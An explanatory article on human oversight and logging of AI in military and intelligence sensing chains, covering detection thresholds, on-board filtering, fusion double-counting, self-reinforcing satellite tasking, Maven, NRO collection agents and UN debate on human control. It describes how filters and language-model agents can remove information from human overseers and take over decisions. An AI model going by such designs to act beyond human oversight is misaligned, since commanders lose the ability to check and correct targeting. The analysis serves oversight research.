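# Human oversight and logging of autonomous AI in military and intelligence sensing systems

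## What AI does between the sensor and the decision

Armed forces and intelligence agencies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to process data from satellites, drones, radars and radio receivers. The software finds objects in images, tracks them as they move, chooses where a sensor should point next, and recommends or triggers a response. Human oversight is how people direct such a system, check its output and stop it. Logging records the system's inputs, outputs and actions so that someone can later reconstruct a decision. Both get harder as software takes over more steps, because fewer people handle the data.

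Agencies automate largely because they collect more data than their staff can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government and military. Its director, Lt. Gen. Bredenkamp, told Congress in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture* (2026) that the agency's intake of data will more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

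### The chain and its steps

The sensor-to-decision loop runs from collecting sensor data, through machine analysis, to a decision whose effects change what the sensors detect next. It has nine steps, though real systems merge some, skip others and repeat the loop many times.

| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | An order to point a sensor at a place and time | An image, video, radar return or intercepted signal |
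| Detection | Sensor data | Places in the data where an object may be, each with a score |
| Classification | A detected object | A label for it, also with a score |
| Tracking | Detections from successive moments | One path per object, with position and speed |
| Fusion | Tracks and reports from several sensors | One combined entry per object |
| Tasking | A gap or doubt in the combined picture | A new order to a sensor |
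| Recommendation | The combined picture, plus facts about one's own forces | Ranked options or a draft report |
| Decision | Options or a report | An approval, a refusal or a request for more |
| Action | An order | A strike, a warning, a moved unit |

Suppose an army wants to find mobile missile launchers in a mountain valley. A satellite photographs the valley at 09:10, and the picture goes to a trained model, a program that engineers built by adjusting millions of internal numbers until its output matched the labels on thousands of example images. Running the model on the new picture, which is called inference, produces an output such as a box around some pixels with the text "missile launcher, 0.87". Drawing the box is detection and choosing the label is classification, and many models do both at once. The 0.87 is a score between 0 and 1. It works as a probability only if the model is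 well calibrated, so that about 87 of every 100 boxes with that score contain launchers. The score can be much less reliable on terrain unlike the example images.

The operators have set a confidence threshold of 0.80. The software drops any detection that scores below it, neither showing it nor acting on it. The 0.87 box passes, but a second shape, half under a camouflage net, scores 0.62 and is dropped. Lowering the threshold enough to keep that shape would also let through many trucks and shadows.

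The model may run in a data centre or on the satellite. Running it on the sensor platform is called edge processing. A satellite that works this way may send down only the label, the score and a coordinate instead of the full picture, which saves time and radio bandwidth. The US National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and operates the country's spy satellites. Its director, Scolese (2026), told an industry conference in *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities* that the NRO is expanding its use of on-board processing and real-time recognition.

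The 0.87 detection in the valley redirects a second satellite, whose radar works through cloud. Intelligence agencies call it tipping and cueing when one sensor's detection directs another sensor. At 09:50 the second satellite detects a similar vehicle 12 kilometres down the road. Tracking software then has to determine whether both detections are of the same vehicle. Twelve kilometres in 40 minutes is 18 kilometres an hour, a believable speed for a heavy launcher on a mountain road, so the software joins the detections into one track. It could do the same if there were two launchers in the valley. Fusion software adds a radio signal that a third sensor intercepted nearby and puts a single entry on the map, showing one launcher moving south.

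Software then drafts a short report that gives a commander the options of watching or striking the vehicle. The commander picks one, and the result changes what the next picture shows.

### People in, on and out of the loop

A loop is closed if the machine's output triggers the next step automatically, and open if a person has to pass the result on. The launcher search is closed at tasking, where the detection automatically moves the second satellite, and open at the decision.

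A human is in the loop when the system cannot take the next step until a person approves. A human is on the loop when the system proceeds on its own while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system proceeds and nobody approves or watches. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece on the war in Ukraine, defines these phrases for the use of force, but they apply just as well to a step that only discards a detection or turns a camera.

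In the launcher search, the term that applies changes from step to step. Nobody reviews the shapes that score under 0.80, so people are out of the loop at detection. A duty officer who watches the satellite schedule and can cancel the redirection is on the loop at tasking. The commander is in the loop at the decision. A defence ministry could truthfully say this system has a human in the loop, even though that describes only one of its nine steps.

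Ukraine has fielded systems that involve people at different stages, according to the Cipher Brief piece. Avengers, an offensive targeting platform, automatically analyses drone and camera feeds and identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People then validate the targets and allot munitions. Octopus, an interceptor drone, detects and destroys incoming Russian drones under rules of engagement that people set beforehand. It doesn't need human approval for each intercept because a mass attack leaves too little time for that.

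### Written rules and trained models

Weapons that can fire without a person approving each shot have existed for decades. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. Aegis links a warship's radars to its weapons, and Patriot defends against aircraft and missiles from the ground. The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pointed out in a 2026 policy paper that each can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person triggering every shot. In that mode, the system handles every step from radar return to gunfire or missile launch.

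The older software in Aegis and Patriot is traceable because it runs on explicit if-then rules. A simplified rule might classify an object as a threat if it is approaching faster than a set speed, is on a path that ends at the ship, and does not answer an identification signal. Both systems have had fatal accidents. Because the same input produces the same output, engineers can trace an accident back to the rule that fired.

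The model in the valley learned to tell a launcher from a truck through training, not from a rule someone wrote. That distinction is spread across millions of numbers, and an engineer cannot simply read off them why the score was 0.87 and not 0.62. The other difference is distributional shift, a loss of accuracy when new data differ from the training data. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do poorly on Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different. Such a model can keep giving confident answers while it is wrong. ARI wants Congress to legislate a minimum time for human decisions before autonomous lethal engagements, so it has a reason to emphasize these differences, but the technology's buyers acknowledge much of what it says. Scolese called explainability "a major concern" for the NRO and an open area of research.

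Armed forces accept the loss of traceability because trained models work on tasks where hand-written rules never did. Engineers can write rules that define a threat for an air-defence radar, which detects fast objects against a mostly empty sky. Vehicles under trees and people in a street vary too much for such rules.

### Maven, from detection to strike order

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring such models to its intelligence work, starting with drone video that it had too few analysts to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor. The project has since produced two toolkits with similar names, which Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* distinguishes. NGA Maven analyses imagery and video. NGA's deputy director, Markham, told Congress that it produces millions of detections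 and has over 30,000 active users (*National Security Space Programs*, 2026). Maven Smart System is a broader platform that displays such detections on a map alongside many other kinds of data. A senior Pentagon official said at a conference that its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

Maven Smart System covers most of the steps from sensor to decision. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box, and analysts validate the labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, using constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user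 orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through sensor feeds. Maven is therefore a decision-support system, meaning that it recommends or ranks options and leaves the formal decision to a person. People take no part in the initial detection of targets or the ranking of assets.

CSIS pieced this account together from public demonstrations, press reporting and unpublished Palantir documents. These sources are good evidence of how the workflow is supposed to run, but much weaker evidence of how long anyone looked at a given label in a real campaign. The pace of recent campaigns makes that an open question. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using the system needed only about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. During the 2026 war with Iran, the system helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days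 (about 340 a day), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in Harper's report.

### Satellites that cue one another

US agencies have long treated satellite intelligence as a sequence of five steps: tasking, collection, processing, exploitation (working out what an image shows) and dissemination. Sentient, an NRO research programme, set out to turn that sequence into a loop. The NRO (2019) released talking points from September 2016 that list the programme's four core functions: taking in data, working out what they mean and what further information is needed, coordinating satellites to collect it, and interacting with human users. The NRO's *Sentient Program White Paper* (2019) lists the aims of demonstrating automatic tasking and collection, cataloguing normal patterns and detecting anomalous behaviour. This is close to the launcher search with the second satellite.

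Under the plan in the talking points, analysts would be involved throughout the cycle, and tasking, collection and processing would run at machine speed. An analyst cannot approve every redirection that quickly. The white paper's phrase "analyst-driven machine automation" suggests that analysts define the problem and software chooses which images to collect. The NRO redacted parts of both documents, and both describe research and development, so neither is evidence that Sentient ever controlled operational satellites.

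The NRO has added over 200 satellites in two years, and Scolese expects the constellation to outgrow what human operators can manage. According to remarks the NRO published in April 2026, AI on its current satellites provides adaptive tasking, autonomous operation and better coordination within the constellation. People still play a large part at NGA, where experts and military partners sit together to balance competing requests for images. NGA's previous director, Whitworth (2025), described software's part in that process in *2025 HASC Testimony on National Security Space Programs*, citing AI-augmented tasking and automated modelling that prompts new collection. Neither Scolese nor Markham said how often a satellite changes target without a person's approval, a figure that would show how far tasking has been automated.

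### Reports that no person has touched

NGA has circulated finished intelligence products that no analyst handled. In June 2025 Whitworth announced a standard border for them, labelled "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. The border shows whether a machine exploited the image, disseminated the product, or both, and software fills it in from each product's details. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to see this so they could weigh the risk and ask questions. Whitworth added that a human may still need to double-check for targeting, warning and navigation safety, Breaking Defense reported.

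In 2026 testimony, Markham, one of the agency's leaders, said automated tools for detecting change, extracting features and recognising patterns do about 30 percent of its basic analytic work. Bredenkamp, another leader, said analysts use automatic detections, then triage, exploit and disseminate the intelligence themselves. Neither testimony mentions the label. In a May speech covered by Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), Bredenkamp said people would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", a phrase that does not specify which decisions those are.

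*GEOINTeraction Tuesday*, an account from the geospatial-intelligence trade body USGIF, reports that NGA's Dr. Hall thinks dissemination should use ordinary automation and no trained models, because automation is deterministic and reproducible. The same input always gives the same report, as with the older air-defence rules.

### Where language models enter

Language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text that answer in ordinary prose, arrived after the image models and are used mostly near the two ends of the chain. In Maven Smart System they are used at the recommendation step. Users can question a model about their documents and data, and the models can process thousands of computer-vision detections, look for patterns over time and help develop courses of action. An anonymous NGA official credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of a tenfold gain from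 computer vision, but one person's estimate is weak evidence for a gain that large.

CSIS identified the model behind these functions as Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred Claude's use for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which requires vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. When CSIS wrote, it was unclear which company's model would replace Claude. Which model was used matters to anyone who later examines a decision, because two language models can draft different reports from the same detections.

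Language models are also beginning to turn questions into orders for satellites. Operators once commanded each satellite individually. Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 and counting satellites* (2025) reports that the NRO wants users to be able to ask a question such as how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait. Software would then choose which sensors to use and where to point them, and combine the results. By May 2026 the agency was fielding a framework for AI agents (programs that carry out a series of actions toward a goal) to coordinate actions across its systems. Scolese said the agency also aims to have "collection agents" that monitor gaps in what it knows and drive new collection to fill them.

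Whitworth told Congress that NGA has run pilots in which language models sift millions of detections and reports. Such a model works from the output of other models. If one drafted the report on the valley, it could describe the launcher, which scored 0.87, but not the shape under the net, which scored 0.62 and would not be in its input.

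## What people no longer see when the machine filters the data

Visibility is what a person can learn, during or after operation, about a system's data, outputs and actions. In the launcher search, the analyst could see a box with a score of 0.87. The software had dropped the shape under the camouflage net, which scored 0.62, and the analyst had no way of knowing that it had dropped anything.

Explainability is how well people can find out why a model gave a particular output, and it is separate from visibility. An engineer could know exactly which pixels produced the 0.87 and still know nothing about the second shape. An analyst who has every picture and every score has full visibility but may not know why one vehicle scored higher than another. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, points out that knowing which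 data an algorithm weighted most heavily does not explain the ethical judgement about whether to act.

Transparency to the public is a separate issue because it concerns outsiders. An agency can keep a programme secret while its own analysts see every image, or publish a detailed description of a system that shows those analysts very little.

### Data that never leaves the sensor

Edge processing can remove data before anyone sees it. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (Delgado-Rosa, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) proposes an eight-kilogram satellite that looks for aircraft. A detector checks each camera frame in temporary memory. If nothing in the frame scores above the confidence threshold, the computer overwrites it immediately. Otherwise, the satellite keeps the frame and later sends down the coordinates, time, score and a compressed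 piece of the image. The paper describes a design, not operations, and the team tested the detector on ground computers. With this design, nobody could later check whether an overwritten frame had contained an aircraft. If the same filter ran on the ground over stored images, analysts could lower the threshold and run it again.

How much information people lose depends on what the satellite sends. Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026) estimated this loss for ship detection in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, using 68 satellite scenes of harbours, canals and busy coasts. They measured the detector's error rates on test images and applied them to the full scenes, with a threshold of 0.10.

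| What the satellite sends | Data per average scene | Ships missing from what it sends |
|---|---|---|
| A short text record per detection | 0.004 MB | 17% |
| A small image around each detection | 37 MB | 17% |
| Every large image square with at least one detection | 374 MB | 2% |
| The whole scene, with the background heavily compressed | 100 MB | 0% |
| The whole scene at full quality | 1,304 MB | 0% |

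Sending whole squares works well in a harbour because a missed ship usually lies near a detected one. On the open sea, where a square usually holds one ship, sending whole squares would lose about as many ships as sending the small images. Heavy compression loses no ship outright, but the researchers assumed the compression ratio and did not test whether anyone could still recognise a ship in the compressed background.

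Adapting a model to run on a satellite can also change what it finds. Goudemant's team converted their detector to 8-bit arithmetic, which the on-board chip requires. At a threshold of 0.30, the original missed 267 of the 1,649 marked ships in the test images, and the converted version missed 394. False alarms fell from 236 to 198, so the share of alerts that were correct rose from 85.4 to 86.4 percent. Someone who judged the two versions only by their alerts would therefore prefer the converted one, even though it missed more ships.

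### A cleaner screen with more launchers missing

An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose software cuts an army's satellite images of a region into 1,000,000 tiles, 100 of which contain one launcher each. At a loose threshold, the model detects 90 percent of the launchers and falsely flags 0.1 percent of the other tiles. At a strict threshold, it detects 70 percent of the launchers and falsely flags 0.01 percent of the other tiles.

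| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers shown | 90 | 70 |
| False alerts shown | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 41% |
| Launchers not shown | 10 | 30 |

False alerts outnumber real ones at both settings because launchers are so rare, and even a tiny error rate produces many errors across almost a million empty tiles. The strict setting makes the analyst's work much more pleasant, since two in five alerts are real instead of one in twelve. It also triples the number of launchers the analyst never sees, from 10 to 30, and nothing on the screen shows this. The analyst can work out the share of false alerts by checking them, but has to look at tiles the software dropped to work out the share of missed launchers.

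Spot checks of those tiles have to be very large to find missed launchers. At the strict setting, 30 launchers are spread over 999,830 dropped tiles, or about one in every 33,000. An inspector who opened 1,000 dropped tiles at random would have about a 3 percent chance of finding a launcher, and one who opened 10,000 would have about a 26 percent chance. Checking the tiles that scored just below the threshold would be quicker, but it would find only the launchers the model almost detected.

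Goudemant and colleagues measured the same trade-off with real ships. When the satellite sends small images, raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.30 cuts the share of data wasted on false alarms from 28 to 17 percent, but increases the share of ships missed from 17 to 24 percent.

Filtering loses some kinds of objects more often than others. *Real-Time On-Drone Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2026) describes a drone whose camera records many more colour bands than an ordinary one, partly to reveal objects that blend into their surroundings. Raising the drone's detection threshold could suppress detections of those same objects. An enemy who hides launchers under nets is deliberately lowering their scores, which makes the filter more likely to remove them.

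Lowering the threshold recovers only some of the losses. It recovered most of the ships that Goudemant's converted detector had missed. But *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026), a study of models that detect underwater waves in satellite radar images, found 34 scenes that every type of model missed. That number stayed the same as the researchers varied the threshold across a range in which the models found between 70 and 85 percent of the waves.

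### Several filters in a row

Most systems apply more than one filter. If five filters each pass 90 percent of real targets, and their errors are unrelated, about 59 percent of the targets get through all five. People who see only the final output can't tell which filter removed the rest.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at*, traced such losses in software that watches video from the air and sends short reports in place of footage. The software detects and tracks objects, checks whether each is in an unusual place, compares the unusual ones with a text description of what the operator wants, and sends a report once it has accumulated enough evidence. On one flight over a car park, the researchers staged four events, and the software missed three. It never produced a track for a handover. A dark car passed the early filters, but its evidence score reached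 only 3.192, short of the required 3.807. A pickup truck failed the test for unusual places because it had stood in the same spot for the whole flight, so the software had learned to treat a vehicle there as normal.

The software could learn this from the truck because a tracking error made parked vehicles appear to move. Once the engineers had fixed the error, the flight contained too little real traffic for the software to learn what was normal, so it could not report anything. It still sent regular signals to show that the radio link worked, so an operator on the ground could not have told whether the software was unable to report or the car park was quiet.

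The corrected software reported one of seven staged events over four flights, with no false alarms. The study was small and was run by the company that makes the software, and the paper deliberately gives no detection rate. It also warns against judging such systems by how much they reduce the data. The largest reduction, 155,830-fold, came from a flight with no staged events.

### One source that looks like three

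Fusion also hides information by replacing several reports with one entry on a map. Suppose the launcher detection reaches the fusion software by three routes: directly, in a language model's summary, and in a message from an allied headquarters that received the same detection. The map then shows a launcher supported by three reports, and the commander cannot see that all three come from one picture.

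Suppose each report is right 65 percent of the time and, before any report, a launcher is as likely to be there as not. One report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, which gives a probability of 65 percent. Three independent reports raise the odds to about 6.4 to 1, or 86 percent. If the three reports are copies of one another, the probability is still 65 percent, so treating them as independent overstates it by about 21 percentage points.

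Partly related reports fall in between. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built test cases with reports of this reliability. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.7 independent ones when the correlation between their errors was 0.3, and 1.27 when it was 0.6.

Engineers have long known about this problem, which they call double counting, rumour propagation or data incest. The textbook *State Estimation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two systems pass a single estimate back and forth and each treats the returned copy as new evidence. Their calculated uncertainty shrinks to zero, although no new data has arrived. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that an exact correction requires tracking the pedigree of every piece of information. When the pedigree is unknown, engineers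 can use cautious methods that assume the reports may overlap. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), these methods avoid false confidence but lose some accuracy.

Language models make it harder to manage reports that share a source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, counted the reports and ignored a note that they shared a source. Stronger models follow such notes, but that helps only if the note is right. Shao and colleagues told models to count each source once. When the reports from each source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 test cases and ended up further from the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. Systems of several AI agents can also create the overlap themselves. *Epistemic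 Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) points out that launching another agent or asking the same model again adds a report without necessarily adding evidence.

### Sensors that follow earlier detections

When detections determine where sensors look next, a missed object affects the data collected later. Suppose a second satellite takes close-up pictures of every site in the invented region that triggered an alert at the strict threshold. It photographs 70 launchers and 100 false alarms, but none of the other 30 launchers. If engineers retrain the model on these close-ups, the new training set will contain none of the launchers the model missed. If they also use the close-ups to test the model, it will appear to find every launcher.

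The bias can grow with each round of satellite tasking. Suppose the region has two valleys with 50 launchers each, and the model detects 90 percent of the launchers in its images of the open valley but only 50 percent in those of the wooded valley. With equal satellite time, it finds 45 in the open valley and 25 in the wooded one. If the software divides the next day's satellite time in proportion to launchers found, the open valley gets 64 percent of the time, then 76 percent the day after, then 85 percent. By then, nearly all the launchers on record are in the open valley, though the two valleys hold the same number. Real tasking is less mechanical, since people at agencies such as NGA also weigh competing requests for images. The bias weakens if they reserve some satellite time for places with few detections.

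A fixed list of places has a similar effect. The satellite that Delgado-Rosa and colleagues propose switches its camera on only near coordinates that people have programmed in advance, so it will miss an airfield that is not near any listed location.

In *Orbit-AWARE*, Geng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a "self-blinding loop", in which a failing filter discards the evidence that would show it is failing. They tested this with 577 satellite images of a California wildfire, 130 of which showed badly damaged or destroyed buildings. The satellite could send only 58 images. They arranged the images so that the filter's scores became steadily more misleading, until undamaged areas scored higher than damaged ones. An unchanged filter delivered 32 of the 130 images of damaged buildings. The researchers' system, which monitors for signs of trouble and then protects images that the filter would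 discard, delivered 40. A reference method that was given the right answers delivered 54.

The researchers built the reversal into the test, so the results show what is lost when a filter fails this way, but not how often that happens. They also tested an obvious remedy, always setting aside part of the radio link for images chosen without regard to score. That version delivered only 28 important images, four fewer than the unchanged filter. Random samples help people discover that a filter is failing, but they take up room that the filter's best guesses would have used.

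### When the scene changes

Distributional shift, meaning that new data differ from the training data, has already caused problems for Maven. Its image models were trained on images of the Middle East, mainly from the US war in Afghanistan. ARI reports that when US staff tried to use Maven to track refugee movements after Russia invaded Ukraine, they found it was not useful. Because they noticed the problem, they could correct it by collecting satellite images of Ukraine to add to the training data.

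Smaller changes in the scene also affect what a system finds. *SAFARI* (2026) describes an autonomous inspection system that searches for objects planted by its developers. It found 80 percent of them in scenes with roads and tanks, but only 50 percent in a scene with a collapsed building, where the objects stood out less from the background. Even clearly visible, well-lit objects scored below 0.6, so the developers set the threshold at 0.12. At the launcher search's threshold of 0.80, the screen would have shown none of those objects.

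Operators who see only alerts have trouble recognising such a drop. If launcher alerts fall by half after the first snow, the enemy may have moved its launchers or the model may be missing them. Geng and colleagues therefore distinguish a change in the incoming data, which software can measure on its own, from a confirmed loss of accuracy. Confirming a loss requires correct labels or other outside evidence, such as images a person has checked.

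### More output than anyone can read

People can also miss information even when the system stores all of it. At five seconds per tile, looking at the million tiles in the invented example would take about 1,390 hours. At 30 seconds per alert, checking the loose threshold's 1,090 alerts would take nine hours, and checking the strict threshold's 170 would take less than an hour and a half. An analyst with only one shift to do the work has a good reason to choose the strict threshold, even knowing that it hides more launchers.

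Systems that armed forces adopt to save time can produce more than people can check. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* cites investigative reporting that Israel's Habsora system recommended sites to bomb in Gaza at a volume no human analysts could match. An officer may be able to open the evidence for any one recommendation but lack the time to do so for most of them. A separate problem, automation bias, is that people may not properly check the evidence they do open.

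### Davidovic's argument about language-model agents

In all these cases people still choose the filter, even if they don't see its effects. The philosopher Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that agents built on language models take over even that choice. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

1. Language-model agents have four features that make them good at fusing data. They show initiative, for example by directing another sensor when the evidence is thin. They interpret messy and conflicting material. They break a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorder these as events unfold. They also keep a memory of past observations and use it to read new ones.
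2. These features move decisions from people to the agent, including which sensor to trust, how much confidence is enough and when to ask a human. Developers can write a rule about when to ask, but a language model then interprets the rule.
3. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely determine why one target was struck and not another.
4. For human judgement to count, it must at least form part of the explanation and justification of the outcome. A person's presence is not enough, and neither is a person's finger on the button.
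5. So where such agents fuse the data for lethal operations, the human judgement that international proposals require is missing from the step that matters most.

One of the three objections Davidovic answers is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they build and test the agent. Davidovic replies that the agent's goals and memory keep changing after deployment, so the developers' intentions no longer explain what it does. Another objection is that people can supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic thinks it processes too much, too unpredictably, for anyone to supervise it without a second AI system, which would itself have to interpret what the first one did.

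The third objection is that a person still decides whether to strike. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who receives a case from a police officer. The officer reports that the suspect was seen nearby and owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person in good faith. The officer's omission mainly explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor brought the charge.

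The police officer in the comparison is human, which also suggests the strongest reply to Davidovic. Commanders have always depended on staff to filter and summarise reports. If a filtered briefing makes the final decision meaningless, then commanders' decisions were often meaningless long before AI.

When a staff officer rather than an agent leaves something out, the outcome still results from a human judgement, though not the commander's. An investigator can question the officer, and a court can hold the officer responsible. Staff officers also make different mistakes and argue with one another, whereas copies of one model at ten headquarters may all drop the same kind of report. Unlike a human staff, an agent can store everything it discards, provided its designers pay for the storage.

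Language-model agents extend a loss of human control that began with trained image models, so the contrast with older technology is less sharp than Davidovic makes it. In a summary of the paper, Davidovic describes earlier tools as deterministic, with a human deciding in advance what the system should flag or discard. That description fits the if-then rules in Aegis but fits trained image models poorly, because people choose the threshold without writing the rule that gives a launcher under netting a score of 0.62.

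The argument is also conceptual and does not draw on measurements of a fielded system. Its running example is Lattice, a battle-management product from the defence company Anduril, but Davidovic acknowledges that no public evidence shows Lattice runs on a language-model agent. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does call for developing agents for battle management, and the NRO's planned "collection agents" would have the kind of initiative Davidovic describes. The conclusion is most convincing for an agent that chooses what to collect and discards the rest without a record, and weaker for one that ranks reports people can still open. Davidovic allows for such differences and recommends that developers keep some of the controlling rules in ordinary code that no language model interprets.

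### What overloaded analysts would never have watched

Analysts can see far more launchers with AI filtering than they would find by eye. Suppose ten analysts search the million tiles unaided for eight hours, at five seconds a tile. They would view 57,600 tiles, or about 6 percent. If they chose tiles at random and never overlooked anything, they would find about six launchers. With the model at its strict setting, a single analyst sees 70. Experienced analysts would do better than random, since they know where launchers tend to hide, but they would have to find about twelve times as many to match the model.

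ARI, which is critical of autonomous weapons, calls Maven's work on drone video the clearest example of automated recognition improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors, but it gives no figures. Some sensors also produce data that people could hardly use without software. For example, the search-and-rescue drone's camera can pick out objects that are hard to see in an ordinary colour picture.

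A filter can show people far more of what they are looking for than unaided analysts would find, but people using it may know less about what they have missed. The ten analysts know that they skipped 94 percent of the tiles and can tell their commander which valleys nobody has checked, while a screen with 170 alerts appears to cover the whole region. Designers could restore some of that knowledge by displaying how many tiles the software dropped in each valley and how well it has performed on similar terrain.

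Finding more targets may not lead to better decisions, and researchers have barely studied whether it does. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI for intelligence work that uses publicly available information, found no paper that tested whether decisions made with AI support were faster, more accurate or better calibrated.

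## What meaningful human oversight requires

Assigning a person to monitor a filter does not give them control over what it discards. Governments, the Red Cross and campaign groups have argued for more than a decade about how much control people should have. Most of their proposals concern weapons, where a mistake can kill, but the same questions arise when software only discards a detection or redirects a satellite.

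### Four standards

Meaningful human control requires people to have enough information, time and power over a system to direct it and answer for it. Article 36, a British advocacy group, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. Campaigners support the standard mainly to keep people responsible. The Stop Killer Robots coalition told UN delegates in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without meaningful human control over it.

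The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with the laws of war, bases its view of human control on the duties those laws place on attackers, who must tell soldiers from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military gain, and take precautions. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats testing and predictability as essential to meaningful control. It also supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC wanted human control to guide the drafting of a treaty even if the treaty never lists "human control" as a requirement.

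Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, sets the US standard as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, American officials explained why they prefer "judgment" to "control". An operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, by pressing a button each time the machine recommends a strike. A commander could exercise a great deal of judgment beforehand, in choosing the weapon, place and time, and then leave the rest to automation.

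The UK Ministry of Defence asks for "appropriate human oversight" in JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI. The directive covers the ministry's AI in general, so the standard has to fit a supply program as well as a missile. Oversight is a looser word than control, because a person can oversee a system by watching it and reviewing its record without directing each step.

"Ultimate human responsibility" is the newest of the four. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill that Arizona senator Kelly (2026) introduced in June, defines it as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency". That person must be able to understand the context in which the weapon operates, to supervise, intervene in or end its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. The bill would also make the Pentagon keep records of target selection,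 decision logic and operators' actions so that reviewers can check compliance after an engagement.

Kelly's definition guarantees human responsibility only "when appropriate given system design", and the same condition applies to the design requirements for supervision, intervention and manual control. A manufacturer could build a weapon without an abort command and then argue that intervention was not appropriate given the design. As a partial safeguard, the bill would require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without supervision, but the director would apply the same definition.

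### What states agreed at the UN

States have argued over these words under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention.

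The experts' draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which joins the American word to the Red Cross's. Delegates had debated what the phrase meant at their September session that year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The draft listed five measures for achieving it:

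- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Make its effects foreseeable and controllable, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it deactivates or destroys itself.
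- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

An earlier version had also asked for effects that were predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the deletion of that language. The ICRC's working paper shows that the July 2026 draft again included requirements on all four. On the last day of talks in September, US and Russian diplomats pushed through the removal of several safeguards, including those on predictable and reliable operation, ethical considerations, and human review of targets that AI had identified, according to the Washington Post, which cited documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised the Post's account for Xinhua, China's state news agency.

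Austria publicly made much the same complaint. Its delegate said that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The key phrase had also changed to "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the result fell short of the progress delegates had made but was sufficient to start negotiating a treaty.

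Governments could all accept the phrase partly because they read it differently. Austria wants humans always to remain in control, under binding rules. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but that each state should decide its forms and methods. Turkey said at the September session, according to a United Nations transcript, that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

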